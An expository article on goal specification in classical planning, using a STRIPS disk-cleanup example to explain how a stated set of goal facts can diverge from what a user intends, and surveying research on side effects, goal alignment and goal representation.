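# Goals as Sets of Facts in Classical Planning, and the Gap Between Stated and Intended Goals

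## How a planner reads a goal

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called a planner, can work out in advance a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a desired one. In classical planning, the basic form of the problem, the planner has complete information about the starting situation, every action has a single predictable result, and nothing changes except through the actions of one agent. Russell and Norvig (2010) use classical planning to introduce the field in *Classical Planning*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook.

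A user gives a classical planner a goal by listing facts that should be true at the end. The planner accepts any sequence of actions that ends with those facts true, whatever else the sequence changes. Most people care about much more than they list. Someone who asks a colleague to free up space on a laptop doesn't need to add that the only copy of a report should survive. A planner lacks this background knowledge unless someone writes it in, so a plan can meet every formal requirement and still be one the user would have refused. The definition of a planning problem already allows this gap between stated and intended goals.

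### The parts of a planning problem

The definition comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented as a new way of applying theorem proving to problem solving. The program planned actions for a robot called Shakey, and Russell and Norvig judge that its language for describing problems was far more influential than its algorithm. The idea first appears in a technical note by Nilsson and Fikes (1970), also titled *STRIPS*. There, a "world model" was a collection of logical statements about the robot and its surroundings, and a goal was another logical statement. "Push a box to place b" became a formula meaning that some object is a box and is at b, so any box would satisfy it. The program searched for actions leading to a world model from which a theorem prover could derive the formula.

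Later researchers replaced the general formulas with plain lists of facts. In the version that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, use, a STRIPS problem has four parts, written ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

- F is a finite set of facts, that is, statements about the world that are true or false at any moment. Planning papers call them fluents or propositions. F is the planner's whole vocabulary.
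- I is the set of facts true at the start.
- A is the set of actions. Each action a has a precondition list Pre(a), an add list Add(a) and a delete list Del(a), all of them sets of facts.
- G is the goal, again a set of facts from F.

F and A make up the domain model, which stays the same across tasks, while I and G are specific to each task. A state is the set of facts true at one moment, and every fact outside the set is false. Each fact is either in the set or not, so |F| facts give 2^|F| possible states.

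One rule gives the result of performing action a in state s:

> result(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), if Pre(a) ⊆ s; otherwise undefined.

To apply an action, a planner checks that every precondition is in the current state, removes the facts on the delete list, and adds the facts on the add list. To follow a whole plan, it repeats this for each action in order, starting each time from the state the previous action produced. The plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state s contains every fact in the goal G (G ⊆ s). The goal is checked only against the final state, and extra facts in that state don't affect the result. Russell and Norvig give the example of a state in which somebody is rich, famous and miserable, which satisfies the goal of being rich and famous.

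### The disk example

A small problem shows what the test accepts. It adapts a scenario from *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), in which a software agent told to reduce disk use deletes irreplaceable files. Here the disk holds a report and an application's cache, temporary data that the agent can clear only while the application is not running. The problem uses six facts: space-free, report-present, report-copied, cache-present, app-running and app-stopped. At the start, report-present, cache-present and app-running are true and the other three are false. The goal is {space-free}. The agent has five actions.

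| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete-report | report-present | space-free | report-present |
| copy-report | report-present | report-copied | nothing |
| stop-app | app-running | app-stopped | app-running |
| clear-cache | cache-present, app-stopped | space-free | cache-present |
| start-app | app-stopped | app-running | app-stopped |

App-running and app-stopped are separate facts, even though one is the opposite of the other, because STRIPS allows only positive facts in preconditions and goals. An action therefore cannot require that app-running be false. The usual remedy, which Russell and Norvig describe, is to add a fact that stands for the negation and to write the actions so that the two facts always change together.

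The action stop-app is possible in the starting state because its precondition, app-running, holds there. Applying it removes app-running and adds app-stopped, which gives {report-present, cache-present, app-stopped}. In that state, clear-cache becomes possible. The table below traces four plans to the end in the same way.

| Plan | Action | State after the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | delete-report | space-free, cache-present, app-running |
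| B | copy-report | report-present, report-copied, cache-present, app-running |
| | delete-report | space-free, report-copied, cache-present, app-running |
| C | stop-app | report-present, cache-present, app-stopped |
| | clear-cache | space-free, report-present, app-stopped |
| | start-app | space-free, report-present, app-running |
| D | stop-app | report-present, cache-present, app-stopped |
| | clear-cache | space-free, report-present, app-stopped |

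Plan A destroys the report. Plan B copies the report, then deletes the original. Plan C stops the application, clears its cache and restarts it, and plan D does the same but leaves the application off. Most users would prefer some of these plans to others, and some would call A a disaster. All four are valid for the planner because space-free is in the last state of each.

If a planner has any reason to choose among these plans, it is usually length. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) follow a common simplification by counting every action equally, and they call a plan optimal when no other valid plan has fewer actions. Only three actions are possible in the starting state (delete-report, copy-report and stop-app), and of these only delete-report makes space-free true. A is therefore the only valid plan with a single action, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans must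 return it. For a user who also wants to keep the report, {space-free} is what Mechergui and Sreedharan call a misaligned goal.

### How much a goal leaves open

Six facts give 2^6 = 64 possible states. The goal fixes one fact and leaves five free, so 2^5 = 32 of the 64 satisfy it. In general, 2^(n−k) states satisfy a goal that fixes k of n facts, so each added fact halves the number.

Some of the 32 states cannot be reached. For instance, no sequence of the five actions leads to a state that contains both app-running and app-stopped. The agent can reach 16 states from the start, and space-free is true in 12 of them. Those 12 include the last states of plans A to D. They also include a state in which the report and the cache are both gone, nobody has made a copy, and the application is off. The planner would accept that state just as it would accept the last state of plan C, although it would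 be unlikely to end up there, because getting there takes three actions and one is enough to satisfy the goal.

A fact left out of the initial state is false, but a fact left out of the goal may be either true or false. This difference can confuse readers who come to planning from logic or databases. Leaving the report out of the initial state would mean that it doesn't exist, but leaving it out of the goal means that it may or may not exist at the end. Russell and Norvig give the example of the goal of being famous and not poor, which describes every state where the first is true and the second is false, whatever the other facts are. When goals may contain negations, each fact can be required true, required false, or absent, so n facts give 3^n possible goal descriptions. The disk example has 729 possible goal descriptions and 64 states.

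A goal leaves more of the final state open as the domain grows. Russell and Norvig describe an air-cargo problem with ten airports, each holding five planes and 20 pieces of cargo, where the task is to move all the cargo at one airport to another. The goal specifies where those 20 pieces end up, but the other 180 pieces and all 50 planes may finish anywhere.

### The same goal in PDDL

Planners need problems in a form that a computer can read, and the standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined it for a planning competition held that year, so that researchers could run different planners on the same problems. A PDDL problem names its domain, lists the facts true at the start and states the goal. The disk example comes out like this, with one of the five actions above it:

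```
(:action delete-report
   :parameters ()
   :precondition (report-present)
   :effect (and (space-free) (not (report-present))))

(define (problem free-some-space)
   (:domain disk)
   (:init (report-present) (cache-present) (app-running))
   (:goal (space-free)))
```

PDDL has no separate delete list and instead marks a deleted fact with "not" in the action's effect. A goal of several facts joins them with "and", so a user who also wanted to keep the report would write `(:goal (and (space-free) (report-present)))`. In the full language, a goal can also use "or", "not", "imply" and the quantifiers "exists" and "forall", if the domain declares the matching requirement. However, *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* warns that the majority of planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it. *PDDL papers*, a list kept by ICAPS, the field's main conference, says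 that the subset for the 2000 competition left out many features that the first competition had not used.

The richer operators change how a user can describe the acceptable final states. They do not change the moment at which the test applies. Ghallab and colleagues count a sequence of actions as a solution when the agent can carry it out from the initial situation and the goal is true in the situation that results. (A problem may also prescribe a pattern of actions, which the sequence must then follow.)

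Their manual opens with a problem, borrowed from the planning researcher Edwin Pednault, that has the same structure as the disk example. A briefcase (B), a dictionary (D) and a paycheck (P) are at home, and the paycheck is inside the briefcase. The owner wants the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home, so the goal is `(and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home))`. Moving the briefcase also moves whatever is in it, so a valid plan has to take the paycheck out, put the dictionary in and then take the briefcase to the office. If the goal omitted the last fact, a shorter plan would also be valid, which puts the dictionary in and takes the briefcase to the office with the paycheck still inside.

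The paycheck starts at home, so the goal includes that fact only because someone foresaw that a plan might move it. Even then, the goal requires the paycheck to be at home only when the plan ends. In a toy problem from Russell and Norvig, the agent starts with a cake, and its goal is to have a cake and to have eaten one. The solution is to eat the cake and bake another, since the goal only requires the agent to have a cake at the end. For the same reason, adding app-running to the goal in the disk example would still permit plan C, which turns the application off for two of its three steps.

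### Persistence and preference

An action changes only the facts listed in its effects. At the end of plan A, the cache still exists and the application is still running, even though nobody specified that deleting a report does not affect caches or applications. Klassen and colleagues call this rule the frame assumption, after the frame problem, which STRIPS was partly built to avoid.

The difficulty is the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing it all out. Nilsson and Fikes explain it through an earlier system by Cordell Green, which described actions purely by logical axioms. An axiom stating that the robot moves from x to y did not imply that the boxes in the room stay put. That took another axiom, and after every move the program might have to prove again that a given box was still in its place. Nilsson and Fikes chose instead to name only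 the relations that an operator affects and to assume that all the others remain valid. In the disk example, five actions and six facts make 30 pairs, and the action adds or deletes the fact in only 9 of them. The frame assumption removes the need to write a statement such as "clear-cache does not affect report-present" for each of the other 21.

The frame assumption is a rule for computing what an action does, so it doesn't give a planner any tendency to leave the world alone. It determines which facts are true after delete-report, but not whether delete-report is a good choice. All four plans satisfy it, including plan A. A tendency to leave things alone would be a rule for choosing among valid plans, and the definition ⟨F, I, A, G⟩ doesn't include one. Klassen and colleagues use the term side effect for any change a plan makes that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. To obtain plans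 with few side effects, they have to define a new kind of plan and add costs to the problem, which would be unnecessary if the frame assumption already limited side effects.

The usual search methods make the indifference quite concrete. One of them, backward search, starts from the goal and looks for an action that could come last. As Russell and Norvig set it out, such an action must make at least one goal fact true and must not make any goal fact false. The search then replaces the goal with what had to be true beforehand:

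> new goal = (goal \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a).

The delete list does not appear in the formula. In the disk example, the last action in a plan for {space-free} can be either delete-report or clear-cache. Going back through delete-report gives {report-present}, which is true at the start, so the search has found plan A. Going back through clear-cache gives {cache-present, app-stopped}. Only stop-app makes app-stopped true, and going back through it gives {cache-present, app-running}, which is also true at the start, so plan D is complete.

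Backward search never finds plans B and C. Copying the report achieves no goal fact and no precondition, so the search never considers copy-report. It leaves out restarting the application after the cache is clear for the same reason. A careful person would think of both plans, but each contains a step that only takes care of something outside the goal, and backward search discards such steps as irrelevant.

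Forward search, which starts from the initial state and tries actions in turn, can in principle find all four. Its heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, determines which it finds first. One of the most successful heuristics ignores delete lists and measures the distance in an easier problem where actions only add facts. Russell and Norvig describe its use in FF, a planner that won the 2000 competition. In the easier problem, delete-report frees space and the report is still there afterwards. The planner applies the true rule when it moves from state to state, so it never returns an invalid plan, but its distance estimate ignores the loss of facts. The estimated distance from the initial state is one action. Copying the report or stopping the application leaves it at one. Deleting the report reduces it to zero, so a planner that follows the estimate deletes the report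 and stops.

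## Why stated goals fall short of intended ones

Deleting the report is a mistake only by a standard that the planner never received, which is what the user wanted. Mechergui and Sreedharan add that standard to the formal problem as a second set of facts. They write G^H for the goal that the human states and G* for the goal that the human has, which the agent doesn't know. The stated goal is misaligned with the intended one if at least one sequence of actions π achieves the first without achieving the second:

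> result(π, I) ⊇ G^H, but result(π, I) ⊉ G*.

Here result(π, I) is the state that the agent reaches by performing π from the initial state.

Suppose the user in the disk example intends {space-free, report-present} but states only {space-free}. Plan A ends in a state that contains space-free but not report-present, which is enough to show that the stated goal is misaligned. Of the 12 reachable states that satisfy the stated goal, only 4 contain report-present.

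### One bad plan is enough

Under this definition, a goal is misaligned if a bad plan exists, whether or not the planner would choose it. Plan A is the shortest only because deleting the report takes one action. If the agent first needed two more actions to unlock the report, a planner that always returns a shortest plan would return plan D, and the report would survive. The goal would still be misaligned, because the longer plan that deletes the report would still be valid. A user could rely on such a goal for years before a change in the starting state made the bad plan the shortest.

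This makes the definition a strict test. A goal that passes it is safe with any planner, as far as the domain model is accurate. The test is less useful for estimating risk, because a bad plan that no planner would return counts as much as plan A.

Whether a goal is misaligned also depends on what the agent can do. If the agent had no permission to delete the report, none of its remaining actions would remove report-present, so every valid plan would keep the report and {space-free} would be aligned with the same intended goal. A user therefore can't tell whether a goal is complete from its wording alone.

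Mechergui and Sreedharan trace most of the trouble to this dependence. People choose a goal based on their beliefs about the agent, which may be wrong. A user who believes that the agent frees space only by clearing caches has, in effect, a domain model without delete-report. In that model {space-free} is complete, and the user has no more reason to add report-present than to add that the laptop should still exist. But the agent plans with a model that includes delete-report. Much of the research on this problem uses reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour numerically and which people are known to write badly. Mechergui and Sreedharan chose classical planning because goals are easier to state than rewards, and they found that the mismatch between the user's model and the agent's remains.

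In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) apply the same definition to a banking chatbot. A customer asks it to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays the rent as asked, but it does so immediately from the customer's checking account, which triggers overdraft fees.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, argue that users don't mention what they believe is bound to happen. They formalise this with bottleneck states, which every route to the goal passes through. A tourist who asks for a route to an art museum, and doesn't know that the city has a metro, expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. Both are bottlenecks in the tourist's model, so the tourist sees no reason to ask for them. In the agent's model they are optional, and the agent may plan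 a trip by metro instead. These omissions concern the route rather than the final state, but they come from the same kind of mistaken belief.

### Omissions that a longer goal would repair

False beliefs about the agent are one of several sources of incomplete goals. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) describes six situations that can lead people to write a goal whose plans have unwanted side effects. It is a position paper, so the list comes from reasoning about examples, not from observing users. Three of the situations are underspecification in the strict sense, meaning that the vocabulary contains the missing fact and the planner would have satisfied it if the goal had included it.

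In one case, the user doesn't foresee the effect. Someone who sends a robot across a room may not think about the vase in its path, and someone who asks for disk space may not realize that the agent could delete the report. The model represents the danger correctly, but nobody consulted it when stating the goal.

In another case, the user foresees the danger but doesn't know which facts the model contains. A user who would be content with a backup might add report-copied to the goal if she knew the model included it. She could read a list of six facts in a few seconds, but a household robot's model might have thousands.

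The remaining case is a user who expects the agent to use common sense. This user knows that the agent can delete files and that report-present exists, but writes only {space-free} because any colleague would understand that the report should be kept. Klassen and colleagues expect this to become more common as people without training begin to use planners. They also point out that software may translate ordinary requests into formal goals, which would encourage users to expect those requests to be understood as a person would understand them.

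Adding the missing fact to the goal fixes all three in principle, but one addition may not be enough. With {space-free, report-present} as the goal, the shortest valid plan is D, which leaves the application off. If the user also wanted the application running, this goal is still misaligned, and only adding a third fact, app-running, makes C the shortest valid plan. The problem is worst for the user who expects common sense, because there is no obvious end to the things a colleague would take for granted.

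### Errors that a longer goal would not repair

Adding facts does much less in the other situations, and Klassen and colleagues themselves treat some of them as going beyond underspecification.

A user may misread what a fact refers to. Their example is a learned model with a predicate called "small", where the user doesn't know how small an object must be to qualify. In the disk example, a user might require report-copied and take it to mean a copy on another device, when in the model a duplicate in the same folder also counts. Plan B then satisfies the goal as written, but a disk failure would destroy the only copy. The user needs to know what the fact means rather than write a longer goal, since the goal already has an entry for what she cares about. The vocabulary also may not contain the fact she wanted.

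Sometimes no fact expresses what the user wants. None of the six facts in the disk example concerns unsaved work in the application. Plan C seemed considerate and its final state appears harmless, but it stops the application, which could destroy an afternoon's work. The user can't directly ask the planner to protect that work. She could add cache-present to the goal, which would remove any reason to stop the application. But deleting the report would then be the only way to free space, so a goal that includes space-free, report-present and cache-present has no valid plan.

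The model can also be wrong about what actions do. Suppose the application keeps the report inside its cache folder, but the model lists cache-present as the only fact that clear-cache deletes. A user who trusts the model thinks clearing the cache is safe and leaves report-present out of the goal. Even if the user included it, the planner would compute that the report survives plan D and accept the plan, and executing it would destroy the report.

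The formal definition of misalignment doesn't cover all of this. Mechergui and Sreedharan build the intended goal from the same facts as the stated one and assume, as is common in this research, that the user and the agent share a vocabulary. In the disk example, the goal {space-free, report-present, app-running} passes their test even though plan C may destroy unsaved work, because the vocabulary has no fact for that work and the intended goal therefore can't include it. Klassen and colleagues allow for changes outside the model by defining a side effect as a change in the real world, whereas the same group's earlier paper, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, defined it as a change in the modelled state.

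### Why "is that all?" fails

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that if an agent suspects its goal is incomplete, asking the user whether she has left anything out is bound to fail. In their example, a user asks for a cup of tea. She wants it made with water but would never think to say so, because she can't imagine making tea any other way. To answer the agent's question, she has to go through the ways it might carry out her request and look for one she would reject. Every way she can think of uses water, so she sincerely replies that she has asked for everything she wants.

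A question about a particular fact avoids the difficulty. If the robot asks whether she would mind tea made without water, she can answer at once. She also learns from the question that the robot considers this possible. In the disk example, a user who thinks the agent only clears caches would answer "yes" to "is that all?" and "of course" to "do you need to keep the report?" Tulli and colleagues rely on the same difference. They assume that users can recognise a wanted state when somebody describes it, but not that users can list everything they want in advance.

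It is probably too strong to say that a general question to the user is always bound to fail. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, the user wants good tea leaves and gets the stale ones from the bottom of the cupboard. They allow that she may have forgotten to mention quality, and a general question could well remind her. The question would fail for the water, because that omission comes from a belief about how people make tea.

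Specific questions also have drawbacks. The agent can only ask about facts its model represents, so it can't ask about unsaved work if the model leaves that out. It also has to choose among the facts, because users would soon lose patience if it asked about all of them. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm is designed to keep the number of questions low. Finally, the agent may not ask any questions at all. When Sikes and Sreedharan asked language models to name a simulated user's hidden goals, without telling them to ask questions, none of the models asked any.

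### Why planning research could ignore the problem

Klassen and colleagues write in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* that classical planning seems to have overlooked underspecified objectives. They suggest this may be because researchers usually design a domain by hand for a particular task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. The position paper adds that people have often developed the model and the goal together, which left the two "in harmony". The goal described exactly which parts of the modelled state should change, and the actions might include only the effects that mattered for that goal.

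Writing the model by hand can prevent an omission from the goal or hide it. A designer who writes the delete-report action has to think about the report when deciding what goes on the action's delete list. This may prevent the omission, because the same person goes on to write the goal. But a designer who cares only about disk space may leave report-present out of the model and describe the action as adding space-free. Plan A then has no side effects in the model and the goal looks complete, but the user still loses the report. A goal that looks complete in the model is therefore somewhat reassuring only if the model includes the things that people care about.

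Klassen and colleagues make a related criticism of the field's standard benchmarks, including those of the International Planning Competition. These problems assume that the model represents everything relevant and that the goal covers everything anyone wants. If a goal doesn't mention where a truck ends up, the assumption is that nobody minds. A planner can do very well on such problems without being able to notice that a goal is incomplete. Klassen and colleagues propose safety benchmarks for symbolic planning, similar to existing ones for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

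Researchers studying incomplete goals therefore have to create them. Mechergui and Sreedharan took 25 competition problems, treated each published goal as the intended one, and deleted a fact at random to get the stated goal. Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems from five competition domains and removed between one and five facts from the goals they gave the agent. Both teams also gave the simulated user false beliefs about the agent, but they picked the missing facts at random instead of deriving them from those beliefs. This method provides a clear right answer to score against, but it doesn't reproduce the pattern that Tulli and colleagues describe, in which people omit exactly the things they think can't go wrong.

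### The earlier warnings

The disk example comes from a 1994 planning paper, so the word "overlooked" needs some qualification. Weld and Etzioni presented their version at a major artificial intelligence conference and worked within the usual assumptions of classical planning. They paired the disk story with one about a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They concluded that some ways of satisfying an order are worse than others, and that an agent should sometimes refuse. They also proposed constraints that would forbid some side effects and have the agent clean up others, and worked out how a planner could enforce them.

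They also did not claim to be first. They credited Robert Wilensky, and more extensively a 1988 dissertation by Marc Luria, with a precursor of their ban on harmful changes, under the heading of "goal conflict". They cited 1992 work by Hammond, Converse and Grass for the idea of cleaning up afterwards.

So planning researchers had identified the problem and proposed algorithms for it almost three decades before Klassen and colleagues called it overlooked. Their claim is more accurate as a description of how little attention the topic received. Weld and Etzioni had searched research on "plan quality" for ideas, but most of it was about saving actions by making one action serve several goals, which didn't help them. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* doesn't cite Weld and Etzioni's paper, although the two share a subject and a formal setting. Klassen and colleagues report that,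 with few exceptions, recent research on side effects has used Markov decision processes, which have uncertain outcomes and numerical rewards, or similar frameworks.

Weld and Etzioni were mainly concerned with what an agent should do once someone had told it which changes count as harm. Their example safety rule protects every file that has no backup on tape, but a person has to think of that rule and write it down. A user who doesn't foresee an effect, or doesn't know which facts the model contains, can leave out a safety rule as easily as a goal. The later work adds an explanation of why people leave things out.

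### What learned models change

Klassen and colleagues expected the subject to become more pressing as planners moved from hand-built models to models learned from data. The person stating the goal would then no longer be the model's author. She would know less about which facts the model contains and what they refer to, and would never have had to think through the effects of each action. That alone makes several of the six situations more likely.

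They also saw an opportunity in general-purpose models, which might have a very large vocabulary that includes facts unrelated to the task, such as whether a vase is broken. A planner can detect a side effect only if its model has a fact for what changes, so a larger vocabulary could let it detect side effects its user never thought of. It could then look for a plan that changes fewer facts, or show the change to a person before acting.

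Part of the forecast is coming true, at least in research. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a single PDDL domain for robots, pretrained on real-world demonstrations, which is close to the general-purpose model that Klassen and colleagues had in mind. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns STRIPS-style models from images, so the facts come from the data. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses large pretrained networks to invent predicates, the templates from which a planner builds its facts. These projects make it more plausible that people will state goals for models they didn't write, but we would have to study users to find out whether they will then leave more out.

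The hoped-for benefit depends on which facts a learning method keeps. Klassen and colleagues warned that a learned vocabulary has to be rich enough to describe possible side effects as well as the goals that people are likely to state. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which invents predicates for robot planning without hand-designed abstractions, instead derives its criteria from the conditions for sound and complete planning, roughly that the planner's plans work and that it finds a plan whenever one exists. This standard is sensible for getting tasks done, but it gives no evident reason to keep a fact that affects neither the success of an action nor the goal. In the disk example, report-copied is such a fact, because no action needs it and the goal {space-free} doesn't include it. Without it, plans A and B end in the same state, and a planner that looked for side effects couldn't detect that one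 of them had saved a copy of the report.

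## The case for keeping goals as plain sets of facts

One way to fix an incomplete goal is to add the missing facts. On this view, a set of facts like {space-free} is an acceptable form for a goal, but the user left out report-present and app-running. Once she adds them, the shortest valid plan is C. Whoever states a goal should therefore know the model, think about what its actions could damage, and list what must still be true when the plan ends. Most of the arguments for this position come from papers written for other purposes, and one follows from the definition of a valid plan.

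### An exact test and no guessing

When a goal is a plain set of facts, anyone can check whether a plan achieves it. The check requires only the model, the plan and the goal, so a separate program can do it. Keyder and Geffner (2014) relied on this to compare planners in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*. The HSP* family of planners had a known bug that could produce invalid plans in one of the test domains. VAL, an independent checker, confirmed that the plans were valid, so the results were still usable. A user who checks plans this way has to trust the model and the checker, but not the planner.

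A program can also check PDDL's conditions on the course of a plan exactly, because they are defined as precisely as plain goals. Exact checking is therefore a reason to prefer plain goals to instructions that a program has to interpret, but a much weaker reason to prefer them to a richer formal language.

The same test keeps the planner from guessing what the user wants. Suppose the report holds personal data that she is obliged to destroy. An agent that assumed people want their documents kept would work against her, whereas a plain planner follows the goal she wrote. If the result is bad, she can look for the fault in the goal or the model. This makes the planner predictable but not neutral, because it acts as if the user didn't care about any of the facts she left out, and she usually cares about some of them.

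### Facts or numbers

Mechergui and Sreedharan cite Herbert Simon's 1977 work in psychology for the claim that people plan in terms of goals and subgoals. They conclude that people would find goals much easier to state than rewards.

In the disk example, suppose freeing space stays compulsory, each action subtracts one point, and the user assigns r points to having the report at the end and p points to having the application running. Plan A then scores p − 1, plan D scores r − 2 and plan C scores r + p − 3, so C scores highest only if r is more than 2 and p is more than 1. If she gives each 1.5 points, she loses the report, because A scores 0.5 and C scores 0. She would also have to revise her numbers if clearing the cache took more steps. With a plain goal, she lists three facts, and the planner cannot drop any of them to save actions.

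Simon's work is relevant to whether people find the format natural. It gives no reason to expect their lists to be complete, and Mechergui and Sreedharan don't claim that it does.

### Absences and histories as facts

Planning researchers have standard ways to turn "leave no copy behind" and "never remove the report, even for a moment" into positive facts, even though a set of such facts seems unable to express either requirement.

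When a goal requires a fact to be false, the modeller adds a complementary fact, as the first section did with app-stopped. Gazen and Knoblock (1997), in *Combining the Expressivity of UCPOP with the Efficiency of Graphplan*, automated this step in a program that translates problems from the rich language of the UCPOP planner into the minimal language of Graphplan, a faster planner. Wherever a problem relies on the negation of a fact f, the program creates a new fact, not-f, makes it true at the start if f is false, and rewrites the actions so that the two facts always have opposite truth values. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest the same method for side effects that a user wants to avoid.

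A requirement about the course of a plan needs a fact that works as a record. Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, add a "violated" fact for each condition that should always hold. An action that breaks the condition makes the fact true, and nothing makes it false again, so the final state shows whether the condition ever failed. They use these facts to score preferences, but a hard requirement can use them in the same way. Since a STRIPS goal can't ask for a fact to be false, the record needs a complement too. The disk example gets three new facts:

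| New fact | At the start | Added by | Deleted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| not-report-copied | true | nothing | copy-report |
| report-was-absent | false | delete-report | nothing |
| report-never-absent | true | nothing | delete-report |

The goal {space-free, not-report-copied} rules out plan B and still allows A, C and D. The goal {space-free, report-never-absent} rules out A and B. With the five original actions, replacing report-never-absent with report-present would rule out the same plans, because no action can bring the report back. The two facts give different results if the agent has a sixth action, restore-report, which recreates the report from its copy in a compressed form that leaves the space free. The agent could then copy the report, delete it and restore it. The final state would contain report-present, but anyone who opened the folder between the last two steps would have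 found the report missing. Report-was-absent would be true by then, so the plan would not satisfy the goal with report-never-absent.

The method of translating richer goals into ordinary final-state goals is quite general. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, translate goals written in a logic about the past, with operators such as "once" and "since". The translated problem is only polynomially larger. Torres and Baier, in *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals*, do something similar for a logic about the future.

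The translations have drawbacks. Gazen and Knoblock warn that complementary facts can swell the initial state. A relation between two files in a folder of 100, for example, may need up to 10,000 of them. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues tested several ways of building a forbidden condition into an ordinary problem. They found that adding it to the preconditions of actions was often ineffective, and they consider it much more natural to state such a condition directly. The translations also show only that plain facts are enough for a planner to work with, not that people should write them, because a program can do the translating while the user writes in the richer language.

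### Why planner designers keep goals simple

Planner designers have their own reason to prefer plain goals, because planning is already hard even with them. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved using an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Computer scientists generally assume that no algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

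Modest memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. A problem with n facts has 2^n states. If a plan visits a state twice, cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan, so any solvable problem has a plan with fewer than 2^n actions. An algorithm can check whether a plan of at most N actions leads from one state to another by trying every state as the halfway point and running the same check on each half. It reuses its memory as it goes, so it holds only about log N states at once. With 1,000 facts it would need a few hundred kilobytes, but it might have to try 2^1000 halfway points at every level of halving.

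Bylander proved the hardness by expressing any memory-limited computer as a planning problem. Facts record the symbol in each memory cell, actions carry out the computer's steps, and the goal is a single fact, "accept". A goal with one fact can therefore be as hard as any other. Limiting the number of goal facts makes the problem polynomial only if each action also has at most one precondition, and clear-cache has two. The problem keeps its full difficulty even when actions have at most two preconditions and two effects, as in the disk example. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, report that the exact complexity is still unknown for actions with one precondition and one effect.

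So the theorem gives no reason to prefer short goals to long ones. Nor does it give a reason to prefer plain goals to richer ones, at least in the worst case, because De Giacomo and colleagues note that planning for goals about a plan's history is also PSPACE-complete. The reason to keep goals plain is practical. No known algorithm is fast on every problem, so planners depend on heuristics, and designers have built the best of these for the plain format. Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search*, translated goals about the course of a plan into classical problems for this reason. The developers of Fast Downward, the planner that Mechergui and Sreedharan used, have noted that most of their heuristics don't support derived facts, which a planner computes from other facts by rules.

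The difference in speed can be large. Gazen and Knoblock ran 41 test problems that came with UCPOP. UCPOP failed to solve 7 of them within its search limit, after running for between 414 and 980 seconds. Graphplan solved the translated versions of those 7 in under 15 seconds each, including translation time.

Bylander argued that a language restricted enough to guarantee fast planning would lose its generality and could no longer express crucial knowledge about a domain, so he did not recommend simpler languages.

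### The length of the list

The main objection to careful authorship is the amount of work it takes. A user who states one fact has to decide about all the others, so the work grows with the vocabulary. In the disk example, she has five other facts to consider but only four decisions to make, since app-stopped is just the opposite of app-running. In a model with 1,000 facts, she has 999 others to consider, which would take 83 minutes per request at five seconds each. If she also cares what happens on the way to the final state, she has to answer a second question about every fact.

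Even a small planning problem can involve about a thousand facts. Bylander's version of the blocks world, a standard toy problem about stacking blocks on a table, needs b² + b facts for b blocks, so 31 blocks need 992. Those blocks also allow 28,830 different moves, which a user would have to consider as well to foresee every side effect.

She can't protect everything, because no valid plan keeps both the report and the cache, so she has to judge which facts matter.

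All this assumes that she can consult the vocabulary. Otherwise she has to think of each danger before she can write it down, and a user who can't imagine tea without water will never write that entry. Record-keeping facts are harder still, because a fact like report-never-absent isn't in the model until somebody foresees a plan that removes the report and puts it back.

### Lists written once, and plans shown first

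A defender of plain goals can answer that users don't have to restate every constraint in each goal. In UCPOP, as Gazen and Knoblock describe it, safety constraints are part of the domain description, while each problem has only its own starting facts and goal. An expert can write the constraints once, and they apply to every later goal. In the disk example, the list of constraints might be {report-present, app-running}, so a user who types only {space-free} gets plan C.

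An author can also write far fewer lines than there are facts. All 992 facts about the 31 blocks come from two templates, "x is clear" and "x is on y", and one line beginning "for all files" can protect every file on a disk. Gazen and Knoblock's program expands such lines automatically. This is probably the best reply to the arithmetic above, because an author can think about kinds of things instead of single facts.

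But broad rules need exceptions. A rule that keeps every file also keeps temporary files, which may be the ones the agent should delete. If the user with the personal data asks for the report to be deleted, her request contradicts the background list, and no valid plan exists until somebody decides which takes priority. The list's author, rather than the user, also has to anticipate dangers, for people and tasks she may never encounter. Because a goal's completeness depends on what the agent can do, each action the agent gains may require a new entry.

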